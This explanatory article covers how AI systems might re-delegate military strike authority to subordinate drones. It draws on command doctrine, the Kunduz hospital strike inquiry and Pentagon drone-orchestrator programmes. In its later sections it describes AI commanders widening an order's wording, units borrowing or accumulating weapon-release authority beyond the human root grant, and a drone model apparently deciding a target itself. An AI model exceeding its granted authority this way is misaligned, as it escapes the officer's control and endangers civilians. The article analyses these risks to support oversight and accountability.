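# How AI commanders pass mission authority to subordinate autonomous units

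## Orders, mission envelopes and the step from machine to machine

In machine-to-machine delegation of military authority, an AI system receives a mission from a human officer, divides it among other machines and passes part of its own authority to each of them. That authority can include the right to fire weapons. Delegation is attractive because one officer cannot steer dozens of drones by hand, and the Pentagon already has a programme for software that turns a single order into many. The main danger is that authority grows as it passes down, so that the last machines in the chain can together do more than the officer allowed. If a strike then goes wrong, investigators also have to work out who authorized it. Most of the technical work on these problems concerns software agents, which are AI programs that carry out computing and office tasks, and researchers have not tested it on weapons.

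The vocabulary comes from human armed forces, which have long passed authority down a chain of officers and have firm habits about which kinds of authority an officer may delegate.

### Command and control

Command and control are different, though soldiers tend to run the two words together. The Australian Defence Force's doctrine manual *Command* (2024) defines command as the lawful authority that rank or appointment gives an officer over subordinates. Control covers only part of what a subordinate organisation does. An officer who borrows a squadron of aircraft for an afternoon may control where and when it flies, while its own commander remains in charge of its training and discipline.

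Australian law gives the Chief of the Defence Force command of the whole force. The Chief assigns portions of it to others while keeping full command. Officers further down hold narrower authorities for particular operations. All four authorities in the table let the holder direct forces in a specific task, but they differ in what else they allow.

| Authority (Australian Defence Force) | Set missions? | Set tasks? | What the holder may pass on |
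|---|---|---|---|
| Operational command | Yes | Yes | Tactical command, operational control, tactical control; operational command itself only where a higher commander says so |
| Tactical command | Only in line with the mission from above | Yes | Tactical command, tactical control |
| Operational control | No | No | Operational control, tactical control |
| Tactical control | No | No | Tactical control |

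Nobody in the table can delegate more authority than they hold, and some authorities cannot be delegated at all. An Australian officer with national command, the job of protecting Australia's interests inside a coalition, may not give it to anyone else. The United States has a similar rule for the officers who head its large regional and functional commands. According to the Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a paper by trainers who observe US headquarters at work, these officers can delegate operational control and tactical control but never the "combatant command" from which both derive.

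Commanders withhold some authority because lower approval levels, according to Joint Staff J7, make decisions faster but add risk. Authority over strikes that may kill civilians is one example. A former Navy lawyer, writing in Lawfare, recalls a film scene in which a commander wants to launch a drone strike while a young girl stands just outside the building. The commander's legal adviser says the likely harm puts the decision above the commander's level. The lawyer adds that real operations are not so different. The approval level can also change during a war. In the campaign against ISIS, only the commander of US Central Command could at first accept the risk of civilian casualties in a strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that the coalition later gave that decision to the commander of the task force or his deputy.

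Officers who lack an authority sometimes turn to a partner who has it. US military personnel cannot make arrests, for example, so members from other agencies make them at Joint Interagency Task Force South, which pursues smugglers. Joint Staff J7 defends the practice as a search for the right organisation with the right authority, not for loopholes. The defence seems fair as long as the partner decides for itself whether to use its power, rather than simply doing whatever the military asks.

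An Australian officer who delegates authority remains accountable for the mission, the lives of subordinates and the use of resources. A subordinate who delegates in turn answers to the officer above, and so on up to the Chief. The manual's example is a 2017 raid in Yemen in which the US lost a serviceman and an aircraft, and which caused civilian casualties. The head of Central Command said in public testimony that he was responsible for what was done and not done in his region.

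Control can even pass from one unit to another without a message. Hostage and Broadwell (2014), in *Resilient Command and Control*, consider an air war in which the enemy cuts the central headquarters off from its forces. After a preset period of silence, a radar aircraft or a local operations centre would take over directing aircraft in its region under rules the air commander had issued beforehand, but the air commander would retain command. The commander must have stated both the intent and the trigger before the radios failed, or the units cut off would have to wait.

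### Engagement authority

Engagement authority is the right to decide that forces may attack a particular target. Air defence is a clear example because officers there separate this decision from related ones. In the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), which is advisory, the officer in charge of air defence for a theatre of war holds separate authorities to identify, to commit and to engage. These are roughly the rights to determine what an approaching object is, to assign a weapon to it and to shoot. The officer may delegate them to regional or sector commanders, and the U.S. Air Force recommends delegating to the lowest practical level within the rules of engagement and the defence plan. In its example, a base commander receives authority to use the base's own air-defence weapons inside a fixed zone around the airfield that extends no further than short-range weapons can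 reach.

Rules of engagement are directives that set out when and within what limits forces may fight. Joint Staff J7 reads them as permitting force without ordering it. An officer who may shoot still has to judge, from the commander's guidance and intent, whether shooting would serve the mission. Permission can be written down fairly easily as a list of limits, but that judgement is much harder to specify, and it matters more when a machine receives the order.

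### The mission envelope

Officers sometimes describe authority as the "left and right limits" within which they are free to act. Christopher Miller, an engineer who worked on controlling unmanned vehicles, applied the idea to machines. In his paper *Delegation Architectures*, every act of delegation gives the subordinate a "window of control authority", which the supervisor can widen or narrow. A supervisor can delegate by naming a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to achieve on the way, or a set of priorities. The machine must comply if it can and, for all but priorities, report back if it cannot.

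A mission envelope is a window of this kind for a military task. It sets the area, time, target types, number of weapon releases and any conditions under which a system may act without further approval. One condition might require the system to refer a target back to a human if civilians are close by, as in the strike that Lawfare describes.

It matters when an order leaves one of these out. Joey Gagnard, a columnist on defence technology, gives two sample orders for autonomous systems in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*. One tells the machine to look for the enemy within a defined area. The other, for a high-intensity war in a place without civilians, tells it to identify and destroy targets in such an area. Both are only illustrations, but as written the second limits only the area, not the duration, the kinds of target or the number of weapons.

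Even the geographic limit of an order can be vague. Breaking Defense (2026) describes new Pentagon guidance that lets commanders of US bases act against drones beyond the fence line, the previous limit, without specifying how far beyond. An Army spokesperson said that the Army expects commanders to coordinate any action outside the fence. A base commander can manage with this guidance by telephoning someone when in doubt, but a machine needs either a boundary in its instructions or a rule for what to do without one.

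For example, a captain authorizes an AI commander to attack air-defence radars and missile launchers in one marked area for three hours, with six weapon releases. The AI commander may divide this authority among three groups of drones, and each group may delegate one level further.

An AI commander is an AI system that holds a mission envelope and assigns parts of the mission to other machines. Each drone group is a subordinate unit, meaning a machine or group of machines that receives its task and authority from an AI commander. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants from the captain to the drone that fires. Its first grant, which an identified human issues, is the root grant; here it is the captain's authorization. The AI commander re-delegates when it gives a group some of the authority it received from the captain. The chain in this case has at most three grants: captain to AI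 commander, AI commander to group, and group to, for example, a single drone.

### Signatures and credentials

A drone that receives a grant over a radio link has to establish where the grant came from, usually by checking a digital signature. A signature is a piece of data that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A successful check proves that a holder of the secret key signed this exact message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show whether the order was lawful or sensible, who used the key, or whether the key had been stolen.

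A signed credential is a short digital document, signed by its issuer, that states what the holder may do and usually when it expires. It works like a permit that a guard can verify at the gate without ringing the office that issued it. Similarly, when Australian officers delegate their standing authorities, the statement of delegation must be unambiguous, define the degree of authority and state when it takes effect.

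### When the middle link is a machine

In a human chain of command, the captain would give the mission to a lieutenant, who would brief three sergeants. Three things change when an AI commander replaces the lieutenant.

One difference is that machines can issue far more grants of authority than a human officer can. A lieutenant gives a handful of orders in an afternoon, and the captain can listen in. Suppose each of the three drone groups has four drones, and every drone needs its own grant. Dividing the mission once then takes fifteen grants below the captain's, three to the groups and twelve to the drones. If the machines revise the division every thirty seconds as targets appear and drones run low on fuel, they issue 5,400 grants in three hours. These figures are invented, and the rate may be too high or too low, but software can issue grants within seconds, and no captain could read them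 all.

The wording of an order also changes as it is passed down. Some expansion is the point of delegating. In a prototype by Miller and colleagues, a mission leader picked a type of mission, such as putting an enemy airfield out of action, and supplied a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Planning software filled in the rest, and as few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The software could build plans only from a fixed library of tasks that the operator also knew, which kept the expansion close to what the operator meant. An AI commander built on a large language model need not have such a library and can word each order freely. "Air-defence radars and missile launchers" might become "air-defence equipment" in the order to a drone group, which also covers generators, supply trucks and the crew's shelter. A valid signature would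 not reveal this change in meaning, since it would show only that the AI commander had signed those words.

People have the same trouble with words. Operational control includes assigning tasks in American usage, as Joint Staff J7 describes it, but excludes it in the Australian table above. Staff officers from the two countries can resolve the difference by talking, and they have training in common. Australian Defence Force doctrine also expects subordinates to depart from a plan that no longer fits, as long as they keep to the commander's intent. That freedom depends on trust and on a shared understanding that the officers have built up over time, and it is far from obvious that an AI commander and a drone have anything equivalent.

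The third change concerns blame. A lieutenant who passes on a reckless order can face discipline or a court, and so has a personal reason to question it. A machine faces neither. The Australian Defence Force treats technology as a tool that is "neither responsible nor accountable for its outputs". The Cipher Brief column, which favours more autonomy, takes a similar position, that the commander delegates control to the machine but keeps command and bears all responsibility for the mission. Whether a machine may lawfully delegate at all is a separate dispute. If the captain is responsible for everything below, that includes thousands of grants that no human wrote or read. Miller holds that a supervisor who keeps responsibility must also keep the matching authority. In a chain this fast, the captain can exercise that authority mainly in advance, by setting limits in the root grant, and those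 limits have little effect unless they hold at every level below.

Authority amplification is any failure in which the units of a chain can together do more than the root grant allowed. It can happen in three ways, none of which requires a forged order or a broken signature.

1. Shares can add up to more than the whole, as when the AI commander grants three weapon releases to each of three groups and so turns the captain's six into nine.
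2. A unit can borrow authority from another unit, as when a drone with permission only to observe sends a target to an armed drone, which then fires on the strength of its own grant.
3. Permitted steps can combine into a forbidden act, as when two groups each destroy a launcher on a different road out of a village and together block the last way out, which the captain had ordered them to keep open.

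## The Kunduz hospital strike: how an inquiry traced authority through a human chain

Authority can also expand as it passes through an all-human chain. In the early hours of 3 October 2015, a US gunship destroyed the main building of a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. The request for the strike came from Afghan soldiers and reached the aircraft through an American officer and his radio controller. None of them had the authority to order the attack the crew carried out, even on the building they meant to hit.

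U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reconstructs the night in unusual detail. It includes Major General William Hickman's findings and much of the radio traffic. The military blacked out names and many of the times before US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, published the report in April 2016, but the roles are clear.

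### What the ground force was allowed to do

The Taliban captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000 people, on 28 September. Two nights later US Special Forces and Afghan units fought their way back in and took up a defensive position in the police chief's compound. The Americans expected to stay for a day, but Afghan leaders said that their troops would leave if the Americans did. The Americans were therefore still there on the night of 2 October, after almost four days of fighting with little rest.

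The American forces operated under two sets of rules of engagement. Under those of Resolute Support, the NATO mission to train and advise the Afghan forces, a ground force could call in aircraft to defend itself and certain Afghan partners. Under those of Freedom's Sentinel, a separate US operation, a special operations headquarters at Bagram Airfield had been striking targets that contributed substantially to insurgent attacks on coalition troops. Of the 22 air strikes around Kunduz between 29 September and the evening of 2 October, the headquarters directed nine under the Freedom's Sentinel rules and the ground force directed thirteen in self-defence. Pre-assault fire, which means striking a place to prepare for an assault, needed approval from General John Campbell, the Resolute Support commander.

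The ground commander could have an aircraft fire only on people who were attacking his force or a protected Afghan unit. On 2 October headquarters had extended that protection to several Afghan units, provided they were physically alongside the Americans.

On the evening of 30 September, his superiors had given a spoken order approving the plan to enter the city, and the force held every objective before the next dawn. No plan or order specifically covered the nights from 1 to 3 October. Nobody who drafted or approved the plan had consulted the no-strike list, the military's database of protected places, which had included the hospital since October 2014.

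### The Afghan unit

An Afghan special unit planned to clear a compound that night. The compound was about 500 metres from the American position and belonged to the National Directorate of Security (NDS), Afghanistan's intelligence service. The Afghans reported that the Taliban now held it. At about six in the evening, they gave the ground commander the compound's map coordinates. They also asked for air support, and the Americans agreed, provided that it formed part of the overall defence of the force.

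The Afghans knew which building they wanted to raid. Afghan military officials also knew that the hospital was open and treating wounded Taliban, although Hickman's team found that the hospital was not the raid's target. The Afghan unit could plan its own assault, but it had no authority over an American aircraft and could only persuade someone who did. Computer scientists call a person with such authority a confused deputy when another party leads them to use it on that party's behalf.

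An Afghan representative stayed beside the ground commander and described the target through an interpreter. Shortly before the attack, the commander received an Afghan request to "strike now". US tactical guidance did not allow him to declare people hostile based on such reports, and the investigators concluded that he knew this.

### The ground commander

The ground commander was a Special Forces officer who had come to Kunduz without his usual staff. He could not see the NDS compound or the hospital, which was about 930 metres away. Headquarters had told his force by voice where MSF's buildings were, and he later acknowledged that he might have received the hospital's coordinates during the fighting. He had brought no information about protected sites into the city.

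He believed the aircraft was watching the NDS compound. He also said he believed the Afghan convoy had stopped at a crossroads about 600 metres east of its target, pinned down by enemy fire. He based this on his reading of a tracking display, the sound of automatic gunfire to the west, and the Afghan request to strike.

Footage from the gunship's sensors showed the convoy at the edge of Kunduz airfield, about nine kilometres from the crossroads, and nobody was shooting at it. Tracking data also put it near the airfield. The commander had earlier asked the crew to tell him when the convoy came within one kilometre of its target, but it had not come that close. Hickman's team called the commander's account "internally inconsistent" and "implausible" and found that he had wilfully broken the rules of engagement.

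The investigators also found that the tactical commander was unsure which authorities he was operating under that night, and gave this as their most acute example of confusion in the force. Campbell approved both this finding and that judgement. The two are hard to reconcile, although an officer can wilfully exceed a limit that he only half understands.

### The controller

A joint terminal attack controller is a soldier trained to direct aircraft against targets on the ground. The controller at Kunduz was on his first deployment in the role. He worked from a military vehicle, relaying the ground commander's decisions to the aircraft's crew and clearing it to fire on the commander's behalf. He could not see the target either, and he did not tell the crew. At one point he referred to the place "that your sensor is on right now", which gave the impression that he was watching the same picture.

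The controller also changed the meaning of the order, or at least failed to pass on all of it. The commander told investigators that his main concern was self-defence and that the aircraft was to concentrate on heavy weapons and strongpoints. Over the radio, the crew heard that the commander wanted to "lighten the load" for the Afghans and soften the target. When they asked what softening meant, the controller answered that the intent was to destroy "targets of all opportunity" that might impede the partner force. The investigators concluded that the commander did intend pre-assault fire, so they did not hold the controller solely responsible for broadening the order. They relied largely on witnesses' memories for what the two men said to each other on the ground.

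People on the same radio link treated inferences as facts. The navigator reported nine adult men in the compound. Within a minute, with no new observation of them, the controller replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile. Later he asked for a "PAX cocktail" (PAX is military shorthand for people), and the crew had to guess what he meant. He never gave the briefing that military doctrine prescribes for such a strike. That briefing might have exposed how little anyone on the ground could see.

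### The gunship crew

The gunship took off 69 minutes early because the aircraft supporting the ground force had used up its ammunition. The gunship's crew left without a briefing or any chart of protected sites. At 18:47 an officer at the air headquarters emailed them a file showing the hospital's location. The gunship's data link then failed, and the email didn't reach its addressee until 4 October, the day after the strike. Nobody had checked that the email arrived, and nobody had sent the information by radio, which still worked.

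Over Kunduz, the crew avoided a threat from the ground and moved to a wider orbit, where their sensors were less accurate. When they entered the Afghan coordinates, the camera pointed at an open field. They searched for something more like a compound and found the hospital, about 300 metres away.

The navigator asked whether this large complex was the target. The controller asked the commander, who asked the Afghans, and the answer, yes, came back in about fifteen seconds. But the Afghans meant a different building from the one on the crew's screen. Reading out the coordinates of the building on the screen would have exposed the difference, but the crew did not read them out, and nobody outside the aircraft knew them from 01:00 until 02:07.

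The crew then came close to finding the mistake. The aircraft moved to a tighter orbit overhead, and the television camera operator entered the original coordinates again. This time the camera pointed at a different compound, which he thought looked like a prison. It was the NDS facility. He told his colleagues and asked to be completely sure before they declared anyone hostile. "Copy," the navigator answered, and the pilot did not respond. The controller said he had great confidence in the coordinates. The navigator told him that they led to an open field, which was true only of the first attempt.

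So the crew asked for a description instead. It included an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the NDS compound had a vehicle gate only on the south, and the crew settled on the hospital. The ground party later confirmed that the target was a T-shaped building, which matched the main hospital building. The description therefore fitted the hospital better than the NDS compound, the intended target. A partly redacted footnote suggests that investigators interviewed several Afghans who had been in Kunduz but could not establish who had supplied the description, which leaves the start of the chain unknown.

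The crew's authority was separate from the ground commander's. No one could fire without the aircraft commander's consent, and he had a duty to question an order that looked unauthorized. He was well placed to do so because his crew could see both the convoy, which was not under attack, and the hospital, where they saw no weapons. They never told the ground commander that they saw no weapons. Several of them had doubts. After the message about softening the target, one asked, "So he wants us to shoot?", and the camera operator complained that the controller was being vague. But the crew accepted the ground party's word that the people below were hostile.

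### The half hour of firing

At 02:07 the crew radioed the target's coordinates to the air headquarters, but nobody there acknowledged them. The first rounds landed at 02:08. At 02:19 MSF's country representative called the special operations headquarters to say that an air strike was hitting the hospital.

Staff there called the aircraft but did not order it to stop. They asked for the coordinates and whether the position was attacking friendly forces or someone had only reported it. The reply was that someone had reported it as under Taliban control. This undercut the claim of self-defence, but the firing continued. According to the inquiry's findings, headquarters realized at 02:25 that the target was the hospital, but according to its narrative, an officer announced this at 02:33. The ground commander's order to stop reached the crew at 02:38.

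### The rule that the controller named

The controller gave the ground commander's initials with the request to attack, to show that the commander had authorized it. The crew then asked which rule of engagement applied, and the controller named a Resolute Support self-defence rule. That rule would not have covered the strike even if the building had not been a hospital.

Self-defence required a hostile act against the Americans or a protected partner, and there was none. The investigators also doubted that the convoy qualified as a protected partner, since no Americans were travelling with it, but they did not need to decide because the convoy was not under threat. The commander's request was for pre-assault fire, which only Campbell could approve. The rules of Freedom's Sentinel did not permit the strike either. On this analysis, an attack on the NDS compound would also have been unauthorized.

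So two separate checks failed, one on the target and one on the authority to attack it, and the first could not have replaced the second. Comparing the building's coordinates with the no-strike list would probably have saved the hospital, but the crew might then have fired on the NDS compound under the same unfounded claim of self-defence.

Hickman's team found that the ground commander had authorized an offensive strike without the authority to do so. It judged the aircraft commander's decision to fire unreasonable because he was responsible for knowing the limits of the ground commander's authority. The navigator had failed to pass on what the crew saw and to resolve conflicting information about the target. The controller's inexperience and imprecise language had contributed to the misidentification. The investigators also concluded that the ground commander and the crew had violated the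 law of armed conflict, chiefly by failing to distinguish a military target from a civilian one.

An earlier review had reached a different conclusion. An officer went through the aircraft's recording with a military lawyer and believed that the strike was procedurally correct. The crew had apparently completed each step, confirming the target and obtaining the ground commander's intent and authorization. Like a valid digital signature, those steps showed that someone had given the order, but not that the person had the right to give it.

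### The inquiry as an audit

Campbell appointed Hickman on 17 October, two weeks after the strike, to replace a brigadier general who had begun the inquiry. Two other generals assisted him, and all three came from outside Afghanistan. They had twelve questions to answer, including who had approved the strike and whether it was lawful. The team began on 18 October and finished collecting evidence on 10 November. Hickman signed his findings the next day, and Campbell approved most of them on 21 November. Officials published the report five months later, after removing classified material and names.

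CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* cites more than 65 witnesses and over 3,000 pages of documents as evidence. The most valuable item was probably the aircraft's recorder, which had captured video, radio calls and the crew's conversations. Investigators could compare a witness's account with what people had said at the time. They also used the convoy's tracking data, strike logs, emails and the date stamp on the message that arrived too late. Visits to Kunduz confirmed that neither building was visible from the police compound.

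The record still had gaps. Because the data link had failed, no headquarters received the gunship's video. A drone that might have watched the strike was over a prison in the south of the city, because the headquarters at Bagram had misunderstood where the Afghans were going. One garbled radio call was attributed to the wrong speaker in the transcript until investigators listened again. Witnesses also disagreed about when the force had found a more detailed map of the city. One said 4 October, after the strike, but the investigators preferred the account of two other officers, who said 1 October.

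Sixteen service members, including a general, faced possible discipline. Campbell acted against twelve of them, with measures that included suspension and removal from command, letters of reprimand, formal counselling and retraining. He referred five people who had returned to the United States, including the officer he had removed from command, to General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command. Votel issued four letters of reprimand or admonishment and sent three aircrew members before boards that would review their flight certification. The fifth person received a written reprimand from an Army commander and had to requalify for the job. According to CENTCOM, the generals chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and because equipment failures and other factors had contributed. *Statement by Secretary of Defense Ash Carter on the Kunduz Investigation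 Report* (Carter, 2016) supported both generals' actions.

Some of the remedies changed the approval process. By 25 October Resolute Support had added the no-strike list to its planning procedure. Campbell also endorsed a recommendation that each headquarters accept the risk that comes with its approval authority, instead of keeping the authority and leaving the risk to the units below. At Kunduz, Campbell had kept the authority to approve pre-assault fire, while the people who might want it were three or four levels below him, tired and in a hurry. Units in that position need a quick way to request more authority, or someone will be tempted to describe an attack as self-defence.

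### MSF's objections and the US reply

To help prevent an attack, MSF sent Resolute Support the coordinates of its sites in Kunduz on 29 September, and staff put two MSF flags on the hospital roof the afternoon before the strike. By that night, at least 35 people in the US and NATO commands had received the hospital's location. According to MSF's own review, as summarized by U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 105 patients were in the building when the firing began, and more than 100 staff and caretakers had been sleeping in the basement. MSF estimated that the attack lasted about an hour, twice as long as the aircraft's recording indicates. In *Attack on Kunduz Trauma Centre, Afghanistan*, MSF's international president, Liu (2015), wrote that the gunship had also shot people as they fled the burning building.

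The military's inquiry agreed with MSF that only non-combatants were killed or wounded and that nobody had committed a hostile act from the hospital. It reported at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later put the number of dead at 42, including 14 of its staff. Central Command said it had relied mainly on MSF for casualty figures and had not verified them independently.

The hospital's markings remained in dispute. The investigators noted that it had no red cross, red crescent or red "H" and thought such a symbol might have prevented the attack. This seems minor compared with the hospital's entry on the no-strike list and the emails that officers had been forwarding for days. The crew could also see a brightly lit building with people walking around it.

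The larger disagreement is over what to call the attack and who should judge it. In MSF's *Kunduz*, a statement issued when the report came out, the organisation's president, Meinie Nicolai, described "an uncontrolled military operation" in a crowded city. She found it incomprehensible that nobody had called off the attack in the circumstances the US described. MSF had asked for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that looks into alleged breaches of the laws of war, and had received no answer. MSF saw the military's report only when the public did, after a two-hour verbal briefing the day before.

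Central Command replied that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but that their failures did not amount to a war crime, a term it said was "typically reserved for intentional acts". According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), Votel, by then the head of Central Command, stressed the five days of fighting before the strike and spoke of "an extreme situation". Fatigue may explain why the ground commander misread a tracking display, but it explains less about the crew, who had watched the hospital for 68 minutes and, as Hickman's team pointed out, were not short of time or fuel.

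MSF's complaint about independence also has some merit. Hickman came from outside Afghanistan, but Campbell, who headed the command under investigation, had appointed him. Campbell rejected several of the general findings, saying they did not concern the proximate cause of the strike. Most of the text of those findings is blacked out, so an outside reader cannot tell whether he was right.

### Questions for an inquiry

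An inquiry into any strike handled by several people in turn has to answer the following questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

1. Who issued the authority, and what did it allow? This requires the rules, orders and lists in force at the time, including their conditions and expiry. Spoken approvals are a weakness here unless someone writes them down.
2. Who passed it on, and to whom? Investigators need a record for every link. The commander's initials over the radio settled one link at Kunduz, but the source of the Afghan description remained uncertain.
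3. What exactly did each person ask for? Only the original words will do, because a later summary may leave out the phrase that widened the order.
4. What did the recipient understand? The crew's recorded conversations helped to answer this, and so did interviews, which have no obvious equivalent in the logs of a machine.
5. Which check failed? Investigators must establish whether anyone ran the check at all, what information that person had, and whether the person could have stopped the strike. Somebody may hold the right information without the power to stop anything, like the camera operator who had found the real target.

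## The Pentagon's orchestrator software: how one order becomes many

At Kunduz, a radio controller turned one officer's intentions into instructions for one aircraft, and some of the meaning was lost. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wants software called an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator to do this kind of translation for whole fleets of drones, boats and ground vehicles. An orchestrator with its own mission envelope becomes an AI commander. The department has been fairly open about how the software will assign tasks, but much less open about the envelope, especially about weapons.

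### The programme

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) brings commercial technology into the US military. On 13 January, DIU (2026), the Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. The winning software must translate a commander's intent, expressed through voice, text and touch, into actions that machines carry out, and it must work with vehicles from any maker. The challenge runs in increasingly difficult rounds called sprints, and companies must complete each one to stay in. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of their selection, with later stages following over the next six months.

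The main motive is a shortage of people. Ukrainian units use one operator for each drone, and Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) points out that American commanders cannot spare the troops for that. In theory, an orchestrator would let one servicemember without special training direct a whole formation in plain English.

On 19 November the department announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that a single operator will be able to direct a mixed fleet "across multiple domains", assigning tasks to different types of vehicle and tracking their activity. Evaluators tested the entries live. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that they considered whether the software reduced the operator's workload and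 could integrate a range of systems. The department will publish the results only when the challenge ends, so outsiders cannot yet tell how often the software misread an order.

The software's users may belong to a new organisation or work closely with one. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs legislation from Congress and has a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It will have its own staff, budget and power to buy equipment. Ryan (2026), summarizing the founding memorandum, says it will support the regional commands, such as Central Command, so the people giving orders through an orchestrator will probably be serving in a regional command's operations. The new command also comes with dedicated careers in autonomous warfare, which is somewhat at odds with the hope that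 anyone could use the software.

### What passes down at each step

DIU's announcement sets goals for an orchestrator but gives no design. Public accounts of Fury, an orchestrator from the Silicon Valley startup Scout AI, describe some of the steps. These accounts are based largely on the company's own demonstration, so they are better evidence of what such software does than of how reliably it works.

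The orchestrator first interprets the order. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, a commander using Fury can say "find the red vehicle" instead of specifying each movement. DIU's guidance to companies contains a harder example, an order to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order does not specify what the vehicles should do if a threat crosses. A sailor would know from the rules of engagement whether to shoot, follow or call for help, but an orchestrator has those rules only if someone has supplied them. At this step, the orchestrator has received a task and whatever weapon authority the operator stated, and no vehicle has received anything. The danger is that the orchestrator will infer more authority than the operator stated.

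The orchestrator then splits the mission into tasks. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes research on underwater vehicles in which one operator gives general guidance to a supervisory agent, which generates the tasks and assigns the roles. That is enough for a seabed survey, but in the example of the captain's attack on air defences, the orchestrator also has to decide how many of the six weapon releases each drone group will get, so it divides authority before handing any over.

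The orchestrator can pass authority down when it assigns the vehicles. TechSpot reports that in Scout AI's demonstration, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) planned the mission and delegated it to models about a tenth as large, which ran on a ground vehicle and its drones. These smaller models issued their own commands to the driving and flight software. One drone then received "computational clearance" to detonate a charge against an unarmed truck. It is unclear from this phrase what gave the clearance, and on whose authority. If the operator had already picked out that truck, the machines passed down only the task of reaching and destroying it. But a model exercised engagement authority if it decided that the truck on its camera was the target.

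A Pentagon test on 8 January had the same ambiguity. The test, part of a related effort called Swarm Forge, used four drones, with one leading the other three against simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader would "identify what needs to be hit", which suggests that the leader chose the targets. But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. On that account, the leader would have passed only a task to the other drones.

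Finally, the orchestrator monitors the mission and reassigns vehicles. According to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarm control*, when one of Fury's aircraft finds the target, the software redirects the others. It also enforces limits on the fleet, including timing, priorities and "operational authorities". If the enemy shoots down a drone that had permission to fire, another armed drone, so far cleared only to observe, might take over its task. Whether the second drone also gets permission to fire is a separate decision. Software that automatically transferred permission along with the task would widen that drone's authority without anyone having chosen to.

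Uncrewed Systems Technology describes a human operator supervising Fury throughout, while TechSpot reports that the strike went ahead without real-time human intervention. Both could be true if the operator watched and did not step in.

In its announcement, DIU calls the human "the ethical decision maker" and says an order may contain desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities. The announcement does not specify who may approve a weapon release, whether the orchestrator may give that authority to a vehicle, or whether the vehicle may pass it on. The November announcement, as Newsroom America published it, does not settle these points either. Officials have been more explicit about Swarm Forge. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that, at an event in summer 2026, they wanted to see the "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions that included "Find, Fix, Finish" targeting. "Finish" means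 to strike the target, though a person could still have approved the target beforehand.

Some of those involved want to keep language models away from weapons. The Decoder reports that defence officials told Bloomberg generative AI should only translate commands, not control how the drones behave. OpenAI, which has partnered with two of the competing companies, seems to have accepted a similar limit. Sources told Bloomberg Government for *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) that its technology would turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in weapons integration or targeting authority. This limit is sensible, but it protects less than it appears to. If a captain forbids firing "near" civilians, the model translating the order has to turn "near" into something a drone can measure, and the distance it picks helps determine which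 targets the drone may attack.

### Vehicles that assign tasks among themselves

In the designs described so far, one program receives the order and hands out the work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, is pursuing an alternative in which AI agents organise themselves. Its call for research proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), describes central orchestration as small-scale, "rigid, and fragile", and groups of agents assembled ad hoc as risky and unpredictable. DICE is meant to produce theory and algorithms for an approach between the two.

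DARPA (2026) set out the idea in slides for prospective bidders. Each agent sees only part of the situation, and its picture of the world only partly matches the others'. The agents share the plan and its context, make decisions locally and switch roles as conditions change. If the enemy destroys some of them, the rest carry on.

Under such a design, all twelve drones would receive the captain's mission, with no AI commander above them. A drone that found a launcher would tell its neighbours, and those with enough fuel and a weapon would decide among themselves which one attacked.

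A central orchestrator lets software count weapon releases and record which vehicle received which grant in one place. It can also keep each grant narrow, so that a drone searching for radars has no authority to fire. But an enemy who jams or destroys the orchestrator stops all reassignment. Drones that organise themselves avoid this weakness, but their twelve copies of the plan can diverge, and no single copy of the weapon-release count is certain to be right.

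If any drone may have to take over any role, the simplest arrangement is to give every drone the whole mission envelope before launch, including the authority to fire. Nothing then needs to be re-delegated, but the drawback is that each drone holds more authority than it would under an orchestrator. DARPA promises in its notice that the agents will remain "under human control". That could mean that a person approves each strike, or only that a person set the limits before take-off.

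In practice the designs overlap. Fury has a central planner, but the models on its vehicles also issue commands. DIU's guidance requires an orchestrator to keep working when its links are intermittent, and warns that the software may eventually have to run without cloud access.

### How an order loses its meaning

Every level of a delegation chain restates the order for the level below, and with software agents, the person at the top may never see the final wording. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how such agents get permission to act and describes five layers: a human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, an orchestrator, its sub-agents, and the tools that carry out the final action. Delegation through these layers is difficult because it is transitive. A person authorizes the orchestrator,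 which authorizes a sub-agent, which then acts with authority from someone who has had no contact with it and may not know it exists.

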